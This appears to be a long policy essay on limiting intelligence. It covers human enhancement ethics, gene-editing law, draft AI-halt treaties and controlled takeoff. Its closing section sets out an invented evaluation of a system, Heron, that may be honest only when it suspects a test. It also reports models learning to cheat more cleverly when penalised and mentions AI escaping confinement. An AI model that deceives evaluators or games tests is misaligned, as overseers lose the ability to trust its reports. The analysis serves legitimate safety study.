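This weakens one reason for applying the limit to people, the fear of a self-improvement loop, because an enhanced engineer would have to wait a generation to see the results of her own improvements. Implants could shorten that delay if someone learned how to make them improve reasoning.

A gain of seven points also leaves people within the existing human range. If such a gain shifts the whole bell curve, the share of people with an IQ above 145 rises from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 177. That is about four times as many very clever people, but no new kind of mind. A cap on human ability would presumably have to be set above the level of the cleverest person alive, since nobody wants to punish people for the intelligence they were born with, and no available method would take anyone past that cap. A limit on human intelligence would start to matter only with iterated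 selection, large-scale editing or much better implants.

### The argument for including people

The strongest reason to slow human enhancement anyway comes from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. Their 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and their later defences of it make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. It is easier to harm a great many people than to help them to the same extent.
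2. As scientific knowledge grows, the means of doing mass harm come within reach of more people.
3. Making people more intelligent speeds up that growth, and adds to the number who can use the results.
4. Human moral instincts change much more slowly. In *Moral Enhancement*, a popular version of the case, Savulescu and Persson trace these instincts to the small, close-knit groups in which people lived for most of their history.
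5. A small minority will always be willing to misuse what they know, and with powerful enough weapons a single misuse could end civilisation.

They conclude that cognitive enhancement makes catastrophe more likely unless people's moral character improves too. If safe and effective moral enhancement is a long way off, that is a good reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement in the meantime.

The argument depends heavily on the fifth premise, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly engineered virus if they could make one, and that this proportion stays the same as more people gain the skill. The chance that at least one skilled person is willing is about one in ten thousand when a thousand people have the skill, nearly 10% when a million do, and close to 100% when a hundred million do.

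The third premise is weaker, at least for now. If making the virus takes an IQ above 145, raising everyone's IQ by seven points would multiply the number of capable people by about four. But that would take decades, whereas cheaper equipment, published methods or an AI system that explains each step could add far more capable people in a few years. So although the argument was about human enhancement, it better supports limiting machines.

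John Harris, a philosopher at Manchester and a supporter of enhancement, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He objected to moral enhancement by drugs or genes because he thought it would take away people's freedom to do wrong, without which there is no virtue in doing right. He also thought that people become morally better largely by reasoning better, so cognitive enhancement already helps make people more moral. Holding it back, he argued, would delay discoveries that save lives, including defences against the disasters that worry Persson and Savulescu.

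Persson and Savulescu replied to Harris in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013). They denied that a person whose biology inclines her to kindness is less free than anyone else, and they argued that knowing the right thing to do is often not enough to make people do it. This seems right. Many intelligent people have used their intelligence to do terrible things, and becoming a better biologist doesn't make someone gentler. But Harris's point about delay still stands even if intelligence doesn't make people good. It requires only that extra intelligence would help the many people who want to cure diseases more than the few who want to spread them, and the two sides disagree about whether it would.

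Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, use the point about delay to argue against the proposal. Moral enhancement would need a great deal of new science, so holding back cognitive enhancement would also hold back the moral enhancement that is supposed to make it safe. As a rule for governing human intelligence, the proposal would therefore impose a halt that delays the condition for lifting it.

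Others doubt that anyone could administer moral enhancement. *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, notes that the people designing the programme would still have the usual moral defects, because it would not yet have improved them. Robert Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, objects to the power it would give to those in charge. He draws on the idea that a person is unfree whenever somebody else could interfere with her choices at will, even if they never do. Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God machine" that would intervene only when someone decided to do something seriously wrong. Sparrow argues that people living under it could still be unfree, and that any real technology for shaping behaviour is much more likely to serve bad ends than good ones.

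### Enhanced people as the way out of a halt

Some of the people who most want to halt AI would deliberately exempt human enhancement from the ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued that humanity should use the time a halt provides to make some people much more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long been interested in the subject. Its announcement *New Paper* (2013) records that Shulman worked on the embryo-selection paper while he was a research fellow there.

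Supporters of human enhancement argue that alignment is too hard for today's researchers, at least at the speed AI is moving. Handing the problem to AI systems would mean trusting systems that nobody yet knows how to align. Enhanced people would be easier to trust because they would have human brains and human attachments, and would grow up in families over two decades, giving others plenty of time to notice if something was wrong. If they are right, a limit on the capabilities of both machines and people would keep the world in a halt that nobody could end.

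The plan's weak point is that the gain is small. Ten thousand children selected for a seven-point IQ advantage would include about 57 with an IQ above 145, compared with about 14 in an ordinary ten thousand. The extra 43 would help if they all chose to work on alignment, which they might not, but a government could probably get more by paying a few hundred existing mathematicians to change fields. The plan needs much larger gains, which would require iterated selection or large-scale editing, and neither is ready. Because the children would then need another twenty or thirty years to grow up, the halt would have to last for most of a working lifetime. Some supporters of controlled takeoff doubt that any halt would last that long, which is one of their reasons for wanting supervised AI systems to help with alignment instead.

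People able to solve alignment could probably also find more efficient ways of training AI, and a single such discovery could weaken a compute limit for everyone. Persson and Savulescu would recognise this risk. Vinge's worry about an enhanced elite also applies. Having human parents and a human childhood is some reassurance about a person's character, but many brilliant people in history did great damage.

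Neither side needs a rule that treats people and machines the same. Someone who fears enhanced people could want a separate, slower approval process for the strongest enhancement methods. Someone who sees enhanced people as the solution could accept supervision of those methods if it did not amount to a ban. They would still disagree about how long approval should take.

### What the law already forbids

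Governments have restricted changes to human biology for decades, mostly to protect the children who would result. The main treaty is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997. Article 13 permits an intervention that modifies the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. Editing an embryo to make a cleverer child fails both conditions. About thirty European countries have ratified the convention, but Britain, Germany, the United States and China have not.

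In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited with CRISPR. He told a summit on genome editing that the edit would make the girls, known as Lulu and Nana, resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Their father had the virus, but clinics already had a standard way to avoid passing it on. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo.

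Four months after the announcement, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called in *Nature* for a moratorium, though not a permanent ban, on heritable genome editing, meaning changes that pass to later generations. Countries would "voluntarily commit to not approve any use" until they had met certain conditions, as quoted in BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*. After an initial period of perhaps five years, a country that wanted to go ahead would give public notice, consult other countries and show broad agreement at home. Each country would still decide for itself. The proposal is much looser than the AI treaties, which cover a technology that could put everyone at risk if a single country went ahead.

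A second call came in May 2025, when the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy jointly requested a 10-year moratorium (*Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They cited too little evidence of safety, few medical uses that other treatments could not serve, and no worldwide agreement on the ethics (ISCT, 2025). The alliance represents companies whose treatments change a patient's own cells without affecting descendants, so its members have a commercial interest in the public distinguishing their work from editing that does affect descendants. But the safety concerns have independent support. ISCT lists a June 2026 article in *Chemical & Engineering News* reporting that base editing, a more precise relative of CRISPR, fixed some mutations in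 human embryos and created others.

By then companies had become interested. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a start-up whose investors include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was working towards gene-edited babies. The same month, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) criticised commercial efforts to make such editing seem normal and rejected the claim that the technology is ready. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026), Smith and Hunt made the same case and added the danger of mosaicism, where an edit reaches only some of an embryo's cells, and the prospect of eugenics and greater inequality.

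Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* describes heritable editing as banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the world. The American ban is weaker than this suggests, because it depends on a clause that Congress attaches to its yearly spending law. The clause stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and the ban would lapse if Congress did not renew it.

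Embryo selection does not edit genes, so these bans do not cover it. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) explains that Australia, Britain, France, Italy and Switzerland, among others, allow selection only to avoid disease. The United States largely leaves the choice to clinics and parents, which is why the companies that offer it are there. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that parents can now choose embryos by predicted risk for thousands of diseases and by the odds of specific traits. Herasight, one of these companies, includes height, longevity and IQ among the traits it offers.

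All these rules depend on the method and purpose of an intervention. They show that many countries will forbid a biological technology before it works well, but He Jiankui's case shows that a prohibition alone does not stop a determined scientist with a small laboratory. Because none of the rules sets a maximum level of intelligence, they are poor evidence that governments would agree to limit how intelligent people can become.

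### Treatment, enhancement and the implant

Laws that permit treatment and forbid enhancement need a line between the two, but there is no natural place to draw one on the scale of intelligence. Doctors often diagnose intellectual disability from an IQ below about 70 together with difficulties in daily life. Raising a child's expected score from 68 to 72 might then count as treatment, and raising it from 128 to 132 as enhancement, even though the same method might produce both gains. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* uses obesity to make the general point. A doctor may define obesity by a body-mass cut-off, and moving a patient from just above it to just below it changes her diagnosis but hardly changes her health.

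He's experiment blurs the line in another way. He tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells. Article 13 permits edits to prevent disease, though it would still forbid this one because it is heritable. But *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2019 that mice without the gene do better on some memory tests, so an edit meant to prevent an infection might conceivably affect the mind as well. Nobody knows whether it did so in the twins. An inspector who checked only the purpose of an edit would miss such an effect.

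Munday and Savulescu suggest asking how much a trait affects a child's well-being, which avoids having to call anything a disease. A limit on intelligence would more naturally depend on the level of ability the person ends up with. That would let a child with a poor genetic start catch up with everyone else, and would treat a four-point gain in IQ the same at 68 as at 128, as long as both results stayed below the maximum. But this level would be difficult to measure, because an authority would be setting a limit for an embryo using a genetic score that captures perhaps a tenth of the variance in IQ, and could not test the result until years later.

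An implant that runs an AI model would make it harder to draw the line between people and machines. Heat is the first constraint on such an implant, because brain tissue tolerates very little warming. A typical data-centre chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on 700 watts. An implant with the same efficiency running on 50 milliwatts would manage about 3 × 10¹⁰. A model with 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token, so the implant would take about seven seconds to produce each word fragment. For now, an implant that gives someone access to a powerful model would have to connect by radio to chips elsewhere.

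A limit on machines already covers those chips, whether the answers arrive on a screen or through an electrode. Aguirre's tracing method, which stops where a person has significantly changed the input, would also give a sensible result in easy cases. It would stop at a wearer who rejects two of the model's three designs and rebuilds the third, but continue past one who only types what the model sends.

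Vinge's case falls in between: a person and a machine exchange signals so quickly that it is unclear which of them had an idea. A rule for machines alone would cover the model but not the brain, so it might permit a combination more capable than either. Under a rule for all minds, officials would have to test the person with the implant switched on and decide what to do if she exceeded the limit. They can close a data centre, but ordering surgery to remove the implant from someone who has broken no other law would violate most countries' protections for the body.

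Medical implants are another reason to avoid a blanket ban. The woman whose implant turned attempted speech into text depended on two forms of AI, a neural network to decode her brain signals and a language model to choose the most likely words. A workable rule would exempt such devices and regulate the outside models they connect to, at least until someone builds an implant powerful enough by itself to need a limit.

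## The full halt

The most complete proposal for a halt covers only machines, not people. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025 as fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each, borrowing heavily from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Their main model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has had a few failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built bombs, and North Korea signed it but later left. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues don't think it would survive even one with superintelligence, so several of their rules are stricter than the NPT's.

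### Who joins and what they give up

The United States and China would lead the coalition. The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to bring in nearly everyone. Members could own and buy AI chips under supervision, while the coalition would refuse to sell outsiders chips or the machines that make them, and might impose sanctions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes signing treaties difficult. It already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the NPT, and the paper suggests a similar arrangement.

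Members promise not to build superintelligence. Because nobody knows which step would produce it, they also promise not to do anything that brings it materially closer. This rules out training above the compute limit, research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and large groups of chips outside declared sites.

Much AI use and development would remain legal. People could keep using the version of ChatGPT that existed when the agreement began. Hobbyists could train small models without permission, and companies could keep developing AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling or a particular kind of robot. Chips would remain privately owned, though a firm with forty of them might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Factories could make new chips, up to a yearly maximum if the coalition set one.

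All this depends on inspectors being able to tell what the chips are doing. If they can't, the owner must switch the chips off until they can. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop remote monitoring that a capable government could not secretly defeat. Until then, inspectors would have to work on site, and if the coalition had too few of them at the start, a lot of legal AI might stop running.

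### A council of two

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it may add others, but it can act only by consensus. The council oversees a technical body, led by a director-general who serves a four-year term, renewable once. The technical body proposes changes to the limits and keeps a list of approved training methods, and either council member can veto its proposals. A medium-sized training run needs written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors.

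These vetoes could cause trouble in an emergency. If researchers made another discovery on the scale of the transformer, the director-general could make an emergency cut in the limit, but it would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Beijing could refuse if it suspected that Washington had exaggerated the discovery to hold back Chinese companies.

The council must also unanimously approve any challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Read literally, this rule lets the United States and China each block inspections of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical body learns. A country such as India would have neither the veto nor the same right to the data.

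A member that suspects another of cheating notifies that member, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If that doesn't settle the dispute, the council can order closer monitoring, demand that the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging, seizing or bombing the equipment.

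A member with credible evidence can also take such action without asking the council first. It must treat force as a last resort, keep it proportionate, publish its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and take no territory. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. That review is weak in the cases that matter most, because the council needs consensus and can't rule against the United States or China without that country's own vote. The paper's examples of force are all attacks on Iraq or Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if someone bombed a data centre in a nuclear-armed country such as the United States.

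### The version in the book

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has nearly the same fifteen articles and the same compute limits, but it spreads power much more widely. It creates a standing International Superintelligence Agency, where each member country has one vote at a yearly conference.

| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft* |
|---|---|---|
| Council | the United States and China at first | the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
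| Most council decisions | consensus | majority |
| Medium-sized training runs | written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | approved if the agency says nothing for 30 days, though it can extend the wait |
| Challenge inspections | consensus | majority |
| Amendments | the council decides, and other members may only make suggestions | any member can block |
| AI research outside machine learning | restricted if it would bring superintelligence materially closer | restricted as a category |
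| Budget | council members pay | all members pay, roughly on the UN scale |

Eight of the second council's fifteen members could tighten the limit even if the United States and China both objected. That would make the council better at responding to a breakthrough, but the two governments the treaty most needs would also be harder to persuade to accept it, because smaller countries could outvote them.

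The texts also differ on tactics. The book's companion advises against taking smaller steps first, because its writers think the situation is already out of control. Scher and colleagues outline one possible path in six stages, without recommending it. It begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders and some sharing of information. The full agreement comes into force in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth it builds superintelligence.

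### Leaving

The two drafts have almost identical rules for withdrawal. A country may leave if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a condition often used in arms-control treaties. It must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. After it leaves, the remaining members may still take Protective Actions against it.

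A country that followed these rules would gain almost nothing by leaving, so one that wanted superintelligence would more likely keep its chips and ignore the other rules. By the paper's figures, 100,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Over the full twelve-month notice period, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly six times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

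Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. Their draft keeps the chips because people get so much use from existing AI. It also doesn't require the stronger locks they mention, which include switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their permission.

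### Two simpler designs

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

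The statement sets no compute limit, creates no agency and specifies no penalties, which is probably why such different people could sign it. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says it isn't a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, interprets it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (posted as thezvi) as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. On this reading, anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away should expect the prohibition to change very little for years.

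On that reading, the statement would ban only the last step, while Scher and colleagues would also ban the steps before it. Banning only the last step sacrifices much less, but someone has to recognise that step before training begins, and developers can't reliably do that.

Miotti's 2023 plan would ban large training runs everywhere except at a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks). Researchers from all member countries would work there in closed facilities on an isolated network. They would study how to control very capable systems, and the world would share the benefits. MAGIC would also enforce the compute limit on everyone else and maintain an emergency "kill switch". Regulators would rehearse using it, timing how long it took them to halt a training run or withdraw a model from the public.

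### How hard and how soon

The designs rest on different views of how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt, and they plan for one that might last decades. They say a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

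They also doubt that having AI systems do the alignment research could shorten the halt. The first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones may be dangerous before they have solved it. They do not expect governments to have long to agree, citing independent experts whose median dates for AI automating its own research fall between 2028 and 2033.

Miotti felt the same urgency in 2023, when some experts were warning of extreme dangers within two to five years, but his plan assumes that alignment is easier than Scher and colleagues believe, and that a careful team can work at the frontier without an accident. If Scher and colleagues are right, a superintelligence that escaped from MAGIC would be as bad as one that escaped from a company. An isolated network would help against spies, but a fast mind might still talk its way out of confinement, as Vinge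 feared.

The statement takes no position on how hard alignment is. It is compatible with researchers solving the problem in three years or never solving it. Hardin's announcement says that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years, so the statement's supporters presumably think developers could soon build what the ban would forbid.

### Who decides that it is safe

All these halts are meant to end, but the proposals explain how to end them in much less detail than how to start them. None of the fifteen articles in Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement sets a condition for lifting the halt, and the last gives the agreement unlimited duration. The accompanying paper suggests some conditions. Alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems in their field, and there should be an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence.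 Strong controls on misuse should also be in place, and a globally monitored project should build the superintelligence. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

Since the council can amend the agreement by consensus, the United States and China would in effect decide when researchers had met these conditions. No scientific body has a formal vote, and no other country could stop them. Under the book's draft, by contrast, ending the ban would presumably take an amendment, which any member could block, so one small country could prolong the halt for everyone.

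Under Miotti's plan, MAGIC's researchers and world leaders could go ahead once they had "compelling affirmative evidence" of safety. But those researchers would work in the only laboratory that stood to benefit, and their institute would also police its potential competitors. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too easy on the industry.

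The statement leaves the judgement to scientists and the public but does not say how to measure the opinion of either group. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. There is clearly no consensus among them that such AI would be safe. It is much less clear how far the 38% would have to fall before there was one, or whether the survey should ask experts in building AI or experts in controlling it.

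Public support is easier to measure but still needs a definition. The Future of Life Institute's poll found that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that 5% support the current unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for the prohibition and polled only one country. One signatory writes in *the perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. By that reasoning, a poll of Americans shouldn't count as consent from people in other countries, such as Nigeria.

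Gathering the relevant evidence is an even harder problem. During a halt, researchers can study the models that existed when it began and smaller ones trained since. They might learn to stop these models from lying to users or cheating on tests, and do so reliably for fifteen years. But Scher and colleagues themselves warn that the much harder alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. A long record of success with weaker systems would be encouraging, but it wouldn't include the systems that matter most.

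They also don't say how small the remaining risk should be. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that societies take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. This suggests a limit of one in a thousand or lower, and today's alignment researchers seem unlikely to agree on a figure that precise.

### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the exit condition undermines the whole idea. He made this argument in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate on Liron Shapira's podcast with Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Ball said that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence and test it under constraints to find out whether it is safe, because speculation can't settle the question. If the law allows only one group to do this, perhaps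 a cartel of governments, that group has a monopoly, which he said could also be dangerous.

Ball also doubts that lawmakers could define superintelligence without banning things people want. He expects that by about 2030 there will be a system that has largely solved mathematics, beats everyone at programming and legal reasoning, and speeds up AI research, without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. A ban might easily cover such a system. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball says he would have kept quiet if the statement had called for a permanent ban, because he objected to the idea of waiting for proof of safety. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who had assumed that the condition about proof was meant to win over people like Ball.

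Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list the harms society won't accept and make developers show independent experts that their system is unlikely to cause them, as drug companies and reactor builders do. Ball pointed out that this is a licensing system rather than a ban. He added that aviation regulators check that turbine blades and other parts meet technical standards, rather than asking anyone to prove that a plane will never crash. He said nobody has comparable standards for a system as general as AI.

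Tegmark's two examples have different implications. A drug company makes a drug before testing it on volunteers. Doing the same with superintelligence would require the authorised laboratory Ball describes, and a failed trial might harm everyone.

A reactor builder can estimate the risk of a meltdown before construction by testing parts such as pumps. Suppose a cooling system fails once in ten years, and each of two independent backups fails one time in a hundred. All three would fail together about once in 100,000 years, which is within the limit of one meltdown in 10,000 years that Tegmark mentioned. A neural network has no parts that anyone can test in this way, and a system trying to escape might defeat all its safeguards at once, so nobody could multiply their failure rates together.

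Ball therefore seems right that, with present knowledge, somebody would have to build powerful systems before the halt could end. Some supporters accept this. Miotti's plan deliberately creates an authorised monopoly, and Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored project among their conditions for lifting the halt. Their draft also allows the technical body to approve training above the limit for safety evaluations, so a small version of Ball's laboratory could exist from the start.

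Other supporters disagree with parts of the objection. In a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's post, someone named Simeon argued that societies ban unsafe technologies without centralising power and that developers can show safety before they build. Mowshowitz thinks nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, but that people can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things. The blogger Scott Alexander defended stating the goal first and working out the plan later, and asked why even the arrangement Ball fears would be worse than doing nothing. Scher and colleagues also compare a halt with the alternative, which they say might leave one to ten people at a private company in control of the most powerful technology ever made.

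That addresses Ball's fear of a monopoly better than his point about evidence. A shared laboratory under inspection may well be better than a private one, but its researchers would still have to decide how powerful a system to build before they knew it was safe.

### If the answer never comes

Suppose that twenty years into the halt, alignment researchers report real progress but still can't say whether their methods would work on a superintelligence. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the halt would continue, because the council needs consensus to change anything. A halt meant to be temporary could therefore become permanent without anyone choosing that, although members could argue about it at review conferences every three years.

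The halt might not last that long. Scher and colleagues admit that world leaders could one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project building superintelligence despite the agreement against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. A credible rumour of such a project could push them towards building it even if the alignment researchers had no good news. The certifiers would also face pressure to call the evidence good enough, especially if both governments expected large profits from more capable AI.

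Both draft treaties let the technical body propose a new compute limit without an amendment, subject to the council's approval, so the ban could be relaxed in steps instead of being either kept or ended. For example, the council could raise the limit threefold, have inspectors study the resulting models for two years, and then decide whether to raise it again. Scher and colleagues don't offer this as the way to end the halt, and each increase would carry some of the risk that the halt was meant to avoid. But researchers would get somewhat stronger systems to study, and nobody would have to certify superintelligence all at once.

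## Controlled takeoff, in which the limit rises step by step

A controlled takeoff uses increases like these from the beginning. At any given time, the rules limit how capable an AI any developer in a participating country may build. The limit rises only when an agreed authority or group of states decides that the evidence of safety is good enough. They must also be free to refuse an increase, because raising the limit on fixed dates regardless of what inspectors found would delay AI without anyone controlling it.

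AI could also develop slowly by accident, if chips ran short or researchers ran out of good ideas. People would have more time to prepare, but they couldn't count on the slow period lasting, since one new idea might end it.

A company can slow down by itself, though competition limits for how long. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, asked about a hundred people at a talk how far ahead of its rivals a company would be once it had fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answer was that it would have a three-month lead and give up one month of it. A show of hands is weak evidence, but around 40% of the audience worked at leading AI companies.

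OpenAI complained of the same pressure in *People must remain in control of the future*, a blog post from November 2026, citing the "real competitive cost" of pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models that September. The company wants all leading developers to accept evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The proposal has the steps of a controlled takeoff, but the post names nobody who could refuse a developer permission to pass a threshold. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

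### One step of the cycle

A limit might allow AI systems to do a week of a skilled programmer's work without help. Companies would build systems up to that level and stop. For the next year or two, researchers would study how the systems behave and where they fail, and use them to speed up alignment research. A developer that wanted to go further would submit a safety case for the next level, say a month of work, and independent evaluators would look for flaws in it. The authority would then raise, hold or lower the limit, and the cycle would start again.

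As methods improve, the same amount of compute can produce a more capable system. To hold capability at the chosen level, the authority therefore has to keep lowering the compute limit or slow the research that improves the methods.

Lowering the limit is harder because by then people will depend on the systems the authority wants to withdraw. It also works only for models whose weights are still in data centres that inspectors can reach.

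Smaller steps are safer because what researchers learn at one level is more likely to apply at the next, but the agreement has to survive for longer. Suppose the limit rises in total by the equivalent of a thousandfold increase in training compute, and the review at each step takes eighteen months. Doubling the limit each time would take ten steps and fifteen years. Tripling it would take a little over six steps, or about nine and a half years.

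### Evidence for raising the limit

Several AI companies already make promises that resemble part of this cycle. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls them if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, which he calls a tripwire, the company must have certain protections in place or delay the model. He suggests matching each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that people could in principle run and base key decisions on. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through every step of a harmless task of equal difficulty. Such a test is slow and expensive, but a model that fails it probably can't help an amateur with a real weapon. Cheaper tests are reassuring only as long as models fail them.

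Deciding whether to raise the limit is harder, because the system the authority is worried about doesn't exist yet, so the authority needs a measure it can forecast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity in an essay eight days before the company's post, which builds on the essay (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The average of −ln *p* over many tokens is the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69.

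The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives Pachocki's figures for a sample of OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%, which looks small for such a large change in what they could do.

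Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a set level until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's later post also makes monitoring the test for the first threshold, because the company has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

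A limit on perplexity would erode less than a limit on FLOP, because the score improves when a better method lets a developer train a better predictor with the same compute. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, who prefers perplexity for this reason. But Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from letting models think for longer, and a limit at GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

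Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, and adds that developers use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. People also can't tell from the score what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. An authority could use perplexity to decide when to pause and examine a model, but it would need other evidence to decide whether to continue.

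### When a system might be lying

In an invented case, a company trains a system called Heron up to the current limit and asks permission to build a more capable successor. Evaluators have Heron guide forty amateurs through a harmless task as hard as making a biological weapon, and all forty fail. Security experts then let Heron try to break out of a replica of its data centre for six weeks, and it makes no progress. The evaluators wanted to establish that Heron couldn't do these things, so it passes its ability tests.

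The evaluators also want to know whether Heron is honest. They set up 300 situations in which it could get a better score by lying and nobody seems to be checking. It lies in none of them. If these situations were a fair sample of Heron's ordinary work, the evaluators could be 95% confident that it lies less than 1% of the time.

But in 180 of the 300 cases, Heron's written reasoning mentions that the situation looks like a test. The other 120 cases alone would support only the weaker claim that Heron lies less than 2.5% of the time, and even that assumes it writes down its suspicions whenever it has them. If Heron is honest only when it thinks someone might be watching, the 300 tests provide almost no evidence about what it does the rest of the time.

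The company then admits that an earlier version of Heron lied in twelve of these situations, and that the company penalised lying in training until the lies stopped. Heron may have learned either to be honest or to recognise the tests. Researchers have this problem with real models. In the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) reports that AI models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

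The evaluators try one more thing. They train some smaller models to lie on purpose and build a detector that looks for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. It catches 90% of the deliberate liars and wrongly accuses 10% of the honest models. Before using it on Heron, they put the chance that Heron is deceptive at 20%. The detector clears it. If the detector works as well on Heron as on the smaller models, the chance of deception falls to

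(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%.

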